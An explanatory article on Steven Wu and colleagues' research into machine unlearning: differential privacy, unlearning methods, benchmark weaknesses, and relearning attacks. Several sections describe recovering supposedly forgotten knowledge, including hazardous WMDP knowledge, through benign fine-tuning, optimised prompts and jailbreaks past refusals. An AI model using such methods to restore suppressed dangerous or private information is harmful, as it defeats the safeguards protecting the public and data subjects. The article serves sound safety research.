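# Zhiwei Steven Wu on privacy, fairness and whether AI models forget

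## Who is Steven Wu, and what would it mean for a model to forget?

Zhiwei Steven Wu, who also publishes as Steven Wu, is a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. He works on privacy in data analysis, fairness in algorithmic decisions and the evaluation of machine learning systems. According to a speaker's biography at Georgia Tech, he received his doctorate from the University of Pennsylvania in 2017 under Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth, spent a year at Microsoft Research in New York and then became an assistant professor at the University of Minnesota. He later moved to Carnegie Mellon, where he is a "computer science professor", according to his Bluesky profile. *Zhiwei Steven Wu*, his entry in the computer science bibliography DBLP, lists 122 conference papers by 2025. Nearly all of them are joint work, on subjects as different as child welfare decisions and reinforcement learning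 from human feedback. The abstract of *Machine Learning Meets Societal Values* (2020), a talk he gave at Caltech, describes a concern that connects much of his work, that heavy reliance on personal data and machine learning might compromise people's privacy and produce new forms of discrimination.

Since 2024 Wu has also worked on machine unlearning, with Virginia Smith, Pratiksha Thaker, Shengyuan Hu and others. Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data or knowledge. The group's experiments test whether language models changed this way have really forgotten anything. Understanding those experiments requires a clear idea of what forgetting would mean for a model, and the clearest one available comes from differential privacy, which Wu has studied for longer.

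### One person's record

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change what an algorithm outputs. Suppose a hospital publishes the exact number of its patients who have diabetes. Anyone who happens to know the diagnosis of every patient but Anna can subtract and learn hers, though her name appears nowhere. The remedy is to add some randomness to the published number, and the definition fixes how much is enough. An algorithm M is differentially private, with parameters ε and δ, if for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's record, and for any set S of possible outputs,

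P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

Here D is the hospital's data with Anna's record, and D′ is the same data without it. S is any outcome, such as "the published number is above 300". P is a probability over the algorithm's random choices; the patients are fixed. If that outcome has a 10% chance without Anna's record and ε is 0.1, her record can raise the chance to about 11% at most (e^0.1 is roughly 1.105), leaving δ aside. If ε is 1, the limit is about 27%, which is much weaker protection. The definition also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the same factor limits how far her record can lower the chance. For a simple count, random noise with a typical size of 1/ε is enough, because one patient can change the true count by at most one.

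The last symbol, δ, allows for rare failures. An algorithm that printed the whole record of one patient chosen at random from n would satisfy the definition with δ equal to 1/n, so analysts keep δ far below 1/n.

### The retrained model as the standard

Unlearning involves much the same comparison, made after the fact. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) states the problem in its usual form. A developer has trained a model on a dataset and now needs to remove part of that data, called the forget set. The rest is the retain set. The developer wants a model that behaves like the retrained model, meaning one trained from scratch on the retain set alone. Research on language models also uses the two names for test questions. In *Position: LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress* (Thaker, Hu and colleagues, 2024), for example, the forget set contains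 questions that the model should no longer be able to answer, and the retain set contains those it should still get right.

Exact unlearning means retraining the model without the deleted data, or using a procedure guaranteed to give the same result. The best-known method, SISA, divides the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. When a record must be removed, only the model trained on its shard needs retraining. Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing model, usually with further training, and aims to imitate the result of retraining with less computation.

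*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes a standard, modelled on differential privacy, for how closely an unlearned model must imitate a retrained one. The unlearned model replaces M(D) in the differential privacy formula and the retrained model replaces M(D′), so ε and δ limit how far the two may differ. The standard compares probabilities because training is partly random, and two runs on identical data give different models. This definition is satisfying but hard to use. Maini and colleagues point out that it is as difficult to verify after the fact as differential privacy is. Some of the methods that come with a proof also need the second derivatives of the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and Zhang and colleagues consider that calculation intractable for a large language model.

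The main reason not to simply retrain the model is cost. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, a joint analysis by computer scientists and lawyers, Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) observe that retraining discards everything the developer spent on the earlier run. If thousands of people asked for deletion, a developer might have to retrain the same model many times, even after batching their requests. Schemes such as SISA only help if the developer trained the model in shards from the start. Researchers outside the company also often have no access to the training data, as Thaker and colleagues mention.

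Developers also have to identify what to delete. Cooper and colleagues give the example of someone who wants their pictures removed from an image generator's training data. The developer must decide whether to also remove family photographs, or street scenes with that person in the background. Retraining gives an exact answer only after someone has decided which images to remove.

Some argue, as Cooper and colleagues report, that training a model with differential privacy from the start avoids the need to remove anyone's data later, because the model hardly depends on any one person's record. But differential privacy is defined to protect single records, and the removal requests now made of language models often involve many.

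### A person's data and a dangerous topic

Two different parties want models to forget. One is a private individual. Maini and colleagues imagine a person who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article and is unhappy that a chatbot can answer questions about it. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives individuals a right, with exceptions, to have companies delete their personal data. Machine learning researchers often take this right to cover models trained on the data, though Cooper and colleagues stress that this is still disputed. If it does cover models, what has to be forgotten is, at least in principle, a list of records, and the natural standard is a model retrained without them. If the person objects that a company used the records without consent, it may not matter that the retrained model can still guess something about the person, as long as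 the guess rests on data the company was entitled to use.

The other party worries that language models could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, want to remove the knowledge that would make such help possible. Developers already train models to refuse these requests, but attackers find ways around the refusals. A model without the knowledge couldn't provide it even if an attacker got past its refusals.

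In *OpenUnlearning*, a software framework for comparing unlearning methods, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) call tasks with this second aim open-ended, because they target a concept or behaviour rather than particular training examples. Dangerous knowledge can also follow from harmless sources. Cooper and colleagues note that high school chemistry is enough to derive formulas for toxic molecules, and few people would want a model trained without it. So it is unclear which retrained model should be the standard.

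The two aims can even require opposite actions. Li and colleagues suggest that a developer might give the public the unlearned model and keep the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals. That is sensible for a dual-use topic, but it would defeat the purpose of a deletion request, since the company would still be running the model trained on the person's data.

### Removing information and suppressing outputs

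Cooper and colleagues draw a second distinction, between removing information from a model and suppressing it in the model's output. Removal means the data had no influence on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Suppression means the unwanted content is less likely to reach a user, and achieving one does not guarantee the other.

Their example of removal without suppression is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. Its training data contain no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but they include people's own photographs, some from places such as Disney World, and the model can still draw a recognisable Mickey. A user can also put missing information back by typing it into the prompt, and the model may then reason about it as though it had never been removed.

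Suppression without removal is more familiar. A guardrail is a filter or instruction around a model that blocks certain outputs and leaves the weights unchanged. The filter must be able to detect whatever it blocks, so the system as a whole still contains the information. Suppression may still satisfy a court. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice required Google to remove certain results from its European search listings, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. A guardrail helps little once a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without it.

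Most unlearning methods for language models fall between these cases because they do change the weights. But Cooper and colleagues class them as suppression, since they make certain outputs less likely without guaranteeing that the data's influence is gone. On this view, they are more like training a chatbot to refuse than like retraining. This is a harsh judgement, because the inventors of these methods often describe them as removal. Much of the experimental work by Wu and his co-authors bears on whether it is right.

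### The methods and the usual tests

Three methods recur in these experiments. The simplest is gradient ascent. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to make the training text more probable, while gradient ascent adjusts them to make the forget set less probable. Zhang and colleagues showed that these adjustments stay about as strong after the model has lost an answer as before, so the weights keep drifting and the model eventually writes gibberish. They named this catastrophic collapse.

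Their own method, negative preference optimization, adds a brake. It minimises the average, over the forget set, of

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β),

where r is the probability the model now gives to the unwanted answer divided by the probability the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant. Differentiating this expression gives the gradient ascent step multiplied by 2r^β/(1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and so is the multiplier. Once the answer has fallen to a tenth of its original probability, with β at 1, the multiplier is down to about 0.18, and it goes on shrinking towards zero. The model drifts more slowly and stays coherent for longer.

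Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. Li and colleagues trained a model to shift its activations at a chosen layer in a set direction on hazardous text, while keeping them unchanged on ordinary Wikipedia text. An early version, called CUT, obtained the direction by subtracting the activations for "You are an expert at [topic]" from those for "You are a novice at [topic]". The later version, RMU, uses a random direction.

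Researchers mostly judge such methods on a handful of benchmarks, of which four matter here.

| Benchmark | What the model should lose | Starting model | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | The content of the Harry Potter books | Off the shelf | GPT-4 scores answers to 300 questions from 0 to 5 |
| TOFU | Facts about 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors | Fine-tuned on 20 questions and answers per author | Comparison with a retrained model, plus questions on what should remain |
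| WMDP | Expert knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | Off the shelf | Multiple-choice questions, plus related topics from MMLU, a general knowledge exam |
| RWKU | Facts about 200 real celebrities | Off the shelf | 13,131 questions, some of them adversarial |

Of the four, only TOFU makes it practical to retrain a model for comparison. A model learns about the fictional authors in its dataset only through one small round of fine-tuning, which researchers can repeat without the forget set. The other three start from finished commercial or open models, so researchers can judge forgetting only by the models' answers. Both approaches remain in use. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the de facto testbed for language models, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still tests a new method on WMDP, with RMU as the method to beat. Thaker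 and colleagues think the benchmarks give too optimistic a picture of unlearning.

Li and colleagues applied CUT to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, and its accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing would give 25%. Its MMLU score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, although it also lost much of its knowledge of introductory virology. They then checked whether the model still held the knowledge despite its wrong answers. Linear probes, simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off the model's activations, did only slightly better than chance. They took this as a sign that CUT does more than mask the information. They also ran an automated search for a prompt that would break a larger unlearned model. It failed after 2,500 steps, while the same search broke the original model in fewer than 50. However, the prompt search covered just one question from biology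 and one from cybersecurity, and neither experiment trained the model further. These tests can't distinguish a model that never had an answer from one that still holds it in a form the tools can't reach.

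## Do the usual tests show that a language model has forgotten?

Probes and automated prompt searches are tools for a determined attacker, but Thaker and colleagues asked whether unlearned models can handle even ordinary questions. They concluded that the popular benchmarks measure progress poorly and are sometimes misleading.

Thaker and colleagues first looked at how unlearning researchers test their own work. Of 72 papers from 2024 on a public list of unlearning research, 82% tested models on separate sets of forget and retain questions. Five benchmarks accounted for nearly half of all the evaluations, and 31% of the papers used TOFU or WMDP. Thaker and colleagues concede that the list is not a random sample. Chris Yuhao Liu, who maintains it, also co-invented one of the methods they criticise, but the list is still a fair guide to common practice. The benchmarks' inventors had urged caution.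 Li and colleagues warned that testing on WMDP alone could give a false sense of safety, yet Thaker and colleagues cite four papers that tested unlearning only on WMDP.

Keeping the two sets apart makes the task easier than it should be, because a method can score well just by identifying which set a question comes from. Real questions often belong in both. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025), who extended this work in a benchmark called BLUR, give the example of someone asking whether Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. Botulinum toxin is a medicine and a possible weapon, so it is unclear whether a model that has unlearned bioweapons should answer.

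Thaker and colleagues assumed the weakest reasonable adversary, a user who asks normal questions in English on the benchmark's own topic. They ruled out optimised prompts, strings of nonsense characters and access to the weights, so an unusually clever attack can't explain a method's failure.

### Two questions at once

Their first experiment puts two TOFU questions into one prompt. One asks for the notable author born in Astana, Kazakhstan, on 7 February 1952, and the other for the author born in Accra, Ghana, on 17 July 1953. The answers are Nikolai Abilov, whom the model should have forgotten, and Adwoa Ampomah, whom it should still be able to name. A model retrained without the data on Abilov gives a vague answer about historical fiction and then names Ampomah correctly, and an unlearned model should do the same.

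Neither of the two unlearned models in the example does. The one trained with preference optimization, a baseline published with TOFU, replies that it is not sure it can help, so it does not name Ampomah either. The other, which uses ECO, names both authors. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes ECO, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. A small classifier reads each prompt, and if the prompt seems to concern forgotten material, the system distorts the numbers that represent the prompt's words before passing them to the model. Here the classifier mistook the whole prompt for a harmless one.

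Thaker and colleagues then scored many such pairs by how much the answer to the retain question overlapped with the correct answer. Preference optimization and ECO scored well when the retain question came alone and much worse when it came with a forget question. They usually failed by handling the whole prompt as if it were a forget question, so ECO's disclosure of both names was not typical. Gradient ascent, the crudest of the three methods, scored about the same either way, but its overall score was lower than the other two methods' scores on single questions. The scores cover only answers to retain questions, so they don't measure how often forgotten answers leak out.

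Hu and colleagues built combined questions of this kind for four benchmarks. For Harry Potter, they joined each of 200 questions about the series to a question about another work of fiction, such as what Iorek Byrnison's kingdom is called in *His Dark Materials*. They measured ROUGE-L recall, the share of a reference answer that reappears, in order, in a model's answer. The reference was the original model's answer to the retain question alone. The table shows their results for gradient ascent, along with the perplexity of the original model's answers, which is low when a text is fluent and predictable.

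| Benchmark | Recall after gradient ascent: retain question alone | Recall after gradient ascent: combined question | Original model's perplexity: alone | Original model's perplexity: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who's Harry Potter | 0.311 | 0.142 | 1.53 | 1.54 |
| WMDP | 0.234 | 0.056 | 1.38 | 2.12 |
| RWKU | 0.249 | 0.092 | 2.25 | 2.11 |
| TOFU | 0.323 | 0.308 | 1.12 | 1.14 |

On Harry Potter, recall falls by more than half, but some of that drop may come from asking two questions at once rather than from unlearning. The natural control is the original model's recall on the same combined questions, which Hu and colleagues don't report in their main results or in the appendix on TOFU. That recall may not be close to 1. In a sample they print, the original model answers a question about Euler's theorem with a statement about a prime number p. When the same question follows one about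 norovirus, the model instead begins with a positive integer n and its prime factors. The two answers share little wording, so the original model would lose recall here without having unlearned anything.

The other evidence is mixed. The original model's perplexity hardly moves on Harry Potter, so the double question doesn't seem to confuse it there. On WMDP it rises from 1.38 to 2.12, which suggests that the format causes some of the trouble. Gradient ascent loses almost nothing on TOFU, so a double question does not always halve recall. But that model is a poor control because it was already writing near-gibberish (its answers to single retain questions had a perplexity of 163). Unlearning probably does account for part of the fall on Harry Potter, but we don't know how much. Running the original model on the same 200 questions would show this and take little compute. The earlier TOFU experiment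 is more convincing, because it used the correct answer as its reference and one of its three methods held steady under the same format.

Joining two questions is also the easiest kind of overlap. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues wrote 50 questions that can't be split, such as how the One Ring and the Elder Wand reflect the corrupting influence of power. They had another language model grade the answers from 1 to 5. In more than 80% of cases, the unlearned models scored below 3 for what they said about *The Lord of the Rings*, which they were supposed to remember. The original model is again a doubtful basis for comparison, since its own sample answer describes the One Ring as not a physical object. Hu and colleagues also admit that they don't know how a model that had forgotten only Harry Potter should ideally answer.

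### A harmless word in a wrong answer

Thaker and colleagues ran a better controlled experiment on WMDP. They took multiple-choice questions from MMLU, WMDP's retain set, and replaced a random wrong option in each with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget data. They dropped questions containing "EXCEPT" or "NOT", where the new option might have been right. Anyone who knows the answer should find the altered question no harder, and the original Zephyr-7B model generally did slightly better on it. After RMU, the same model's accuracy fell by 28% across MMLU and by nearly 30% on college biology, to roughly the level of guessing. A version of RMU with adversarial training added to make it more robust did worse than guessing in every category.

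Since the original model improved, the unlearning must have caused the fall. But the problem is specific to RMU. Hu and colleagues repeated the test with a longer list of terms, so that an abstract algebra question might include "Mpro", a coronavirus enzyme, among its answer choices. RMU dropped from 61.0% to 49.7%, while gradient ascent, negative preference optimization and SCRUB stayed within about a point of their earlier scores. Hu and colleagues suggest that the other three methods make the forbidden terms improbable, which helps a model reject them as answers.

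A single hazardous word may be enough to disrupt the activations of a model trained with RMU. Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, found a similar trigger when they made a small Llama model unlearn the Challenger disaster. The RMU version reacted to every capitalised "Challenger" but not to "challenger" in lower case. Other methods also caused problems with the word. When asked which letter repeats first in "Challenger", the original model correctly answered L, but five of the six unlearned versions gave a wrong or senseless answer.

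### Passing the test without forgetting

A method can also score well on a benchmark by exploiting the way its questions are written. Thaker and colleagues show this with a filter that searches each TOFU question and answer for the full name of an author in the forget set and, if it finds one, replaces the answer with an apology. The filter blocked every forget question when the forget set held 2 or 10 authors, and 99.7% of them when it held 20, missing only one that gave just a surname. It never blocked a retain question. The model itself had forgotten nothing, and the filter would not work if someone referred to a person by a job or an address instead of a name.

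The example is slightly unfair to TOFU. The filter's near-perfect score is for accuracy, but TOFU also tests statistically whether a model's answers resemble those of a retrained model. A filter that gives a stock apology fails that test, as Thaker and colleagues acknowledge. It would also fail their own paired question, because blocking Abilov's name also removes the answer about Ampomah.

ECO is a more serious case, since Liu and colleagues tuned it to imitate a retrained model. They raised or lowered the strength of the distortion in small steps, depending on which brought the model's scores closer to those expected after retraining. On TOFU, the model's answers with ECO were statistically almost indistinguishable from the retrained model's. On WMDP, ECO lowered Zephyr-7B's biology score to 24.7%, the level of guessing, and left its MMLU score unchanged at 58.9%.

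All of this depends on the classifier. Thaker and colleagues found that the one in the first version of the ECO paper had been trained on the WMDP test questions. The testing software also put a stock phrase before every question, announcing multiple-choice questions about some topic. The topic was often a "college" subject for MMLU but never for WMDP, so the classifier could separate the two sets perfectly by that word. Without the phrase, its accuracy was 37%, worse than tossing a coin. In a later version, Liu and colleagues trained the WMDP classifier only on synthetic questions and kept the real ones for evaluation. This answers the objection that the classifier was trained on the test, and the 37% figure applies only to the first version.

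Such a classifier is hard to build without training it on the test questions themselves. When Thaker and colleagues trained their own on the scientific articles that WMDP supplies for unlearning, it sorted the test questions no better than chance, presumably because articles are so unlike exam questions. When they trained it on half of the questions instead, it did well on the other half.

Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) had already argued, in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*, that guardrails such as these filters should be considered alongside fine-tuning. If a company has published a model's weights before someone asks for their data to be deleted, copies containing the data are already in circulation. Deletion therefore makes sense, they argue, only when the company keeps the weights private and users reach the model through an API, where they see only its outputs. A filter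 can control those outputs too, and nobody had conclusively shown that fine-tuning hides the data more securely.

The argument is sound for curious but honest users, the only kind they considered. It is weaker if the law covers what a company stores as well as what it reveals, and they acknowledge that future rules may require fine-tuning. It also applies less well to dangerous knowledge, because a developer may want to publish a safer model even though older copies exist.

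Their experiments partly support guardrails. Telling Llama-2-7B to behave as if it had never heard of Harry Potter halved its measured familiarity with the books, but its accuracy on HellaSwag, an unrelated test of common sense, fell from 58% to 19%. A similar instruction had no effect on TOFU. Filtering TOFU answers with GPT-4 worked well, but an untrained Llama-2-7B used as the filter let through only 10% of the retain answers once there were ten names to watch for. On WMDP, a filter that checked whether each question would suit a general college exam removed less than RMU, leaving biology accuracy at 47.5% against RMU's 31.2%, but it did less damage to virology, where accuracy was 48.2% against 25.9%.

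If a filter can compete with fine-tuning on a benchmark, a good score on that benchmark is no reason to believe that fine-tuning removed anything from the model. Thaker and colleagues therefore asked for measurements that distinguish the two, for instance by examining the weights directly.

### Recommendations and later evidence

In their position paper, Thaker and colleagues want researchers to say which attackers a method should withstand. They would reserve the word "unlearning" for removing particular training data, and call the suppression of a general topic "censorship" or "alignment". They also want benchmarks to hold back some questions in unfamiliar formats, specify exactly what data a model must lose, and use membership inference, which means guessing from a model's behaviour whether it was trained on a given text. In the long run, they would rather rely on exact unlearning and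 on privacy protections built in from the start, such as differential privacy. Later work is relevant to three of these proposals.

Dorna and colleagues tested how well these measurements detect knowledge. They trained 30 small models on TOFU's forget data in various forms and 30 on similar data without the target facts, so they knew which models had the knowledge. They scored each measurement by how often it would rank a randomly chosen model with the knowledge above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect measurement 1. Much of the evidence from Wu's group relies on ROUGE, which scored 0.79. ROUGE measures how much an answer's wording overlaps with the correct answer's, and an answer that copies the question's wording can overlap even if the name in it is wrong. TOFU's truth ratio, which compares the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers, did best at 0.95.

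Membership inference also did well on this test, scoring 0.81 to 0.93. But its results often changed when Dorna and colleagues stored the unlearned models' weights at lower precision. Since that adds no knowledge, the changes are a reason not to rely on membership inference alone. The most reliable measurement overall was extraction strength, which is based on how little of a text a model needs before it can complete the rest.

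Their comparison of methods shows why finding very little trace of the forgotten data can be a bad sign. On a combined scale where higher scores mean less trace, the retrained model scored only 0.31, while a method that combines gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retain set scored 0.97. That method had overshot, and its behaviour on the forget data was unusual enough to reveal that the model had been altered. The overall ranking put SimNPO, a simplified form of negative preference optimization, just ahead of RMU, but other ways of combining the scores gave very different orders. The comparison also used only TOFU and models of one size, so the ranking is not reliable.

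Peleg and colleagues provide the strongest evidence for testing with unfamiliar question formats. Their benchmark, SUITE, takes 25 facts on each of four topics and asks about them directly, in reverse ("Which shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff?") and indirectly, without naming the topic. A fact counts as forgotten only if no version of any question elicits it. When they trained models on direct questions alone, RMU seemed to leave 4% of the Challenger facts, but the figure was 100% when they counted every type of question. For negative preference optimization, it rose from 16% to 96%.

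Peleg and colleagues also found ways to improve unlearning. Training on reversed questions and a more carefully chosen retain set cut the worst-case figure for negative preference optimization to 12%, though RMU stayed at 100%. Their own method, JensUn++, unlearned all four topics in turn with little loss of general ability, and only about 3% of the facts remained recoverable, even when they added jailbreaks and questions in French and Spanish. So the failures that Thaker and colleagues found can be avoided, at least for a hundred facts in models of up to nine billion parameters. But JensUn++ trains a model to refuse, and SUITE has no retrained model for comparison, so these results show that the facts were thoroughly suppressed, not that they were removed.

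Specifying precisely which data a model should forget is harder outside the laboratory. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026), in *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, point out that a songwriter who wants a model to stop reproducing a song can't list the documents the model learned it from. The words of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in a Python file, a news report about a flash mob and a restaurant review. Their benchmark, CleanSlate, covers 4,616 hit songs and 50 books. It counts a passage as extractable if the model, given 100 characters, has at least a 0.1% chance of producing the next 100 exactly.

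The researchers first built forget sets by searching training corpora for text that matched 50 requested works. Training on these sets with SimNPO removed only about 21% of the extractable passages, on average across six models. When they instead trained on the same passages they would later test, SimNPO removed 99.4%, but also 86.3% of the extractable passages from works nobody had asked to suppress. Losing the ability to recite other songs would matter to few people, and the models kept most of their factual knowledge about the works. But some models lost a good deal of general reasoning ability, and the removal was far less selective than a request calls for.

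The results depend as much on the unlearning method as on the choice of text. On three of the models, one group of search-based forget sets removed 10.5% of the requested passages with SimNPO and 98.2% with another method, UNDIAL, but UNDIAL again wiped out most of the passages it should have left alone. *Confess What You Know* (2026) traces related failures to forget sets that don't match what a model has actually learned, and proposes building them from that knowledge. So far, that approach has covered only facts about named entities. For songs and books, Jha and colleagues found no combination of forget set and method that suppressed the requested works and spared the rest.

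## Can removed information be recovered?

The tests described so far only examine a model's answers to questions. Someone who can also train the model, or compare it with an earlier version, can find out more. Further training can bring back knowledge that approximate unlearning left in the weights. Comparing versions can expose deleted data even after exact unlearning, when the new model was never trained on that data.

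### Training on harmless text

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied benign relearning in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*. This means training an unlearned model on harmless text until it again gives answers it seemed to have lost. Their attacker can train the unlearned model, using downloaded weights or a company's fine-tuning service, but doesn't have the original model or the full forget set. The training text never contains the answers to the test questions. Earlier experiments had often trained on the forget data itself, so nobody could tell whether a model had kept an answer or learned it again.

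Their clearest case uses eight paragraphs of *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*. The researchers trained a chat version of Llama-2-7B on the paragraphs until it could recite them, then made it unlearn them. Next they had GPT-4 write general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione, such as their birthdays and what their wands are made of, and trained the unlearned model on those facts. They then gave the model the first half of 15 80-word passages from the paragraphs and compared its continuations with the original text. They scored the match with ROUGE-L F1, which is similar to ROUGE-L recall but also lowers the score for extra text.

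The model scored 0.84 before unlearning. Gradient ascent cut the score to 0.19, and training on the character facts brought it back to 0.78. Negative preference optimization cut it to 0.03, and the same training raised it to 0.72. With three other methods, the final scores were between 0.44 and 0.53.

As a control, Hu and colleagues took a Llama-2-7B that had never been trained on the paragraphs and trained it on the same character facts. It scored 0.141, against 0.145 without that training, so the facts did not reveal the novel's wording. Restored fluency can't explain the 0.78 either. After gradient ascent the unlearned model often wrote strings such as "Hed Hed Hed", and training on any fluent text might have repaired its English, but a fluent model that was never trained on the paragraphs scores only about 0.14. The wording must therefore have survived in the weights. Still, the test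 used only 15 prompts, and a model trained intensively on a few paragraphs shortly beforehand may recover them unusually easily.

In another experiment, they trained Llama-2-7B on Harry Potter novels and fan discussions, then made it unlearn them. When asked which character campaigns for house-elves' rights, the unlearned model answered "Emily". They then trained it on one of the books, leaving out every sentence that contained "Hermione" or "Granger". After 400 steps it gave the right name, but after 1,600 it answered "Dolores Umbridge". The success rate passed 70% after light unlearning and fell with longer unlearning.

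They found the same with TOFU's invented authors. The attacker's text named one book by each of ten authors, and the researchers tested whether the model could name their other books. After 30 steps of unlearning, the small model Phi-1.5 recovered the missing titles with a success rate of 40% at best, and after lighter unlearning the rate passed 70%. A Phi-1.5 model that had never seen the authors scored 0% after training on the same text.

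Hu and colleagues say this happens because most methods make each word of the forget set less probable given the words before it, but don't break the links between the words. They taught a model lists of first names in which "Anthony Mark" recurred, then made it unlearn them until it never produced the pair. When they next trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony", it began to supply "Mark". The model eventually completed the pair in every test when the original lists had contained it seven times, but never when they had contained it once. This suggests that a fact mentioned only once is harder to bring back than one with many ties to the rest of the data.

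BLUR, the benchmark with the combined questions described above, tests how closely training text must relate to the removed information to recover it. For Harry Potter, Hu and colleagues used a passage about Harry, a text about wizards and magic, and twenty paragraphs of Lorem Ipsum, the nonsense text printers use. For RWKU's celebrities, they used text about films and other celebrities, text about car brands, and the same Lorem Ipsum. The scores are ROUGE-L recall, measured against the original model's answers to the forget questions.

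| Benchmark | Method | Unlearned | After related text | After loosely related text | After nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | Gradient ascent | 0.291 | 0.491 | 0.348 | 0.292 |
| Harry Potter | Negative preference optimization | 0.280 | 0.492 | 0.334 | 0.286 |
| Harry Potter | SCRUB | 0.183 | 0.422 | 0.370 | 0.300 |
| RWKU | Gradient ascent | 0.183 | 0.286 | 0.275 | 0.158 |
| RWKU | Negative preference optimization | 0.109 | 0.247 | 0.259 | 0.096 |
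| RWKU | SCRUB | 0.301 | 0.326 | 0.309 | 0.255 |

Related text usually raises scores most. BLUR also states that relearning raised the score for every dataset and method, even with barely relevant text, but its own figures show that nonsense text lowered all three scores on RWKU. The SCRUB result on Harry Potter is also odd, because nonsense text raised the score from 0.183 to 0.300. SCRUB had left that model much less fluent than the other methods had, so part of the gain may be recovered fluency.

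### Does the training teach the answers?

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) make a more general objection in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*. A test that trains a model may teach it new information, in which case a correct answer doesn't show that unlearning failed. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten about each fictional author in TOFU, and trained Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of them. Phi-1.5 predates TOFU, so it could not have already learned about these authors, but its accuracy on the remaining questions still rose significantly. They conclude that accidental regularities in TOFU make facts about one author predictable from facts about others. Some of the gain may also come from practice at multiple-choice questions. Either way, a relearning test that used such questions would make unlearning look worse than it was.

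They make a similar point about optimised prompts. A string of 100 tokens (the word fragments a model reads) from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 1,500 bits, roughly enough to encode the answers to 55% of a test with 1,300 four-option questions. One such prompt had achieved about that accuracy. This argument is weaker than the TOFU experiment because it shows only that the prompt could have encoded the answers. The search that produced the prompt used fewer than ten examples, so it's unclear how it would have encoded the other answers.

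The controls in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* answer the objection for the two cases where they matter most, the Harry Potter paragraphs and the TOFU book titles. They test Feng and colleagues' question of whether a model that never had the information can pick it up from the relearning text. In both cases, it could not. Both tests also require exact wording, which is much harder to guess than the answer to a four-option question. BLUR's graded test has no such control, and after a model is trained on a passage about Harry, its answers may share more words with the original ones just because it now writes about Hogwarts. Hu and colleagues also found that harmless text restored much of the hazardous knowledge that models had seemed to lose, but they published no such control for that result.

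Measured recovery also depends on the format of the test. Feng and colleagues found that relearned models regained their old accuracy when they had to choose the letter of an answer. When the researchers compared the probabilities the model gave to the full text of each answer, the recovery was much weaker, especially after negative preference optimization. They recommend that evaluators state how much information a test could inject and report results for several test formats.

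### Forgetting that resists training

Some methods make removed information harder to recover. One is JensUn, the forerunner of the JensUn++ method described above, which Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts*. It trains a model to answer "No idea" to questions about what it should forget and to keep its original outputs on the retain set. It measures the distance from each target with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions with their average and has an upper limit.

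This makes the early steps gentler. Let q be the probability the model gives to the next word of the refusal. With the more common Kullback-Leibler divergence, the push on the model's output scores has size 2(1 − q). With JensUn it has size

q(1 − q) · log((1 + q)/q).

At the start, the model hardly ever refuses. If q is 0.01, the first expression gives 1.98 and the second about 0.05. A large change at this stage damages the model in ways that later training doesn't repair, whereas JensUn changes the model gradually and can run for longer.

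Singh and colleagues tested JensUn on 100 questions about five little-known historical topics, counting a fact as forgotten only if the model failed every rephrasing of its question. After the default 200 steps of unlearning, a Llama model with three billion parameters answered none of them. Training it on unrelated text brought back 3%. Training it on the retain set, a harder test because that set covers the same topics, brought back 23%. Doubling the unlearning to 400 steps reduced that figure to 3%, so JensUn's durability in the harder test depends on longer unlearning. In the same test, a method that used the Kullback-Leibler divergence went from 2% to 51% even after 400 steps. RMU went from 12% to 24% after 200 steps, about the same final level as JensUn at its default setting.

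The researchers also trained a JensUn model on the forget questions for two of the five topics. After 200 steps, it could answer 5% of the questions on the other three topics, and after 1,000 steps it could answer 15%.

Results are worse for private information, which most methods remove only shallowly, leaving traces across several of a model's deeper layers. JensUn may be an exception, but it was tested on a hundred historical facts in a small model, which is weak evidence about personal data. A well-controlled relearning test can show that knowledge survived, but it can't show that the knowledge is gone, because a failure means only that this particular training didn't recover it.

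### What two versions reveal together

Retraining without the deleted data avoids all of these problems, because the new model was never trained on it. But the old model was, and anyone who kept a copy can compare the two. *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (Bertran, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which Wu co-wrote, shows how much this comparison can reveal, even for a model as simple as linear regression.

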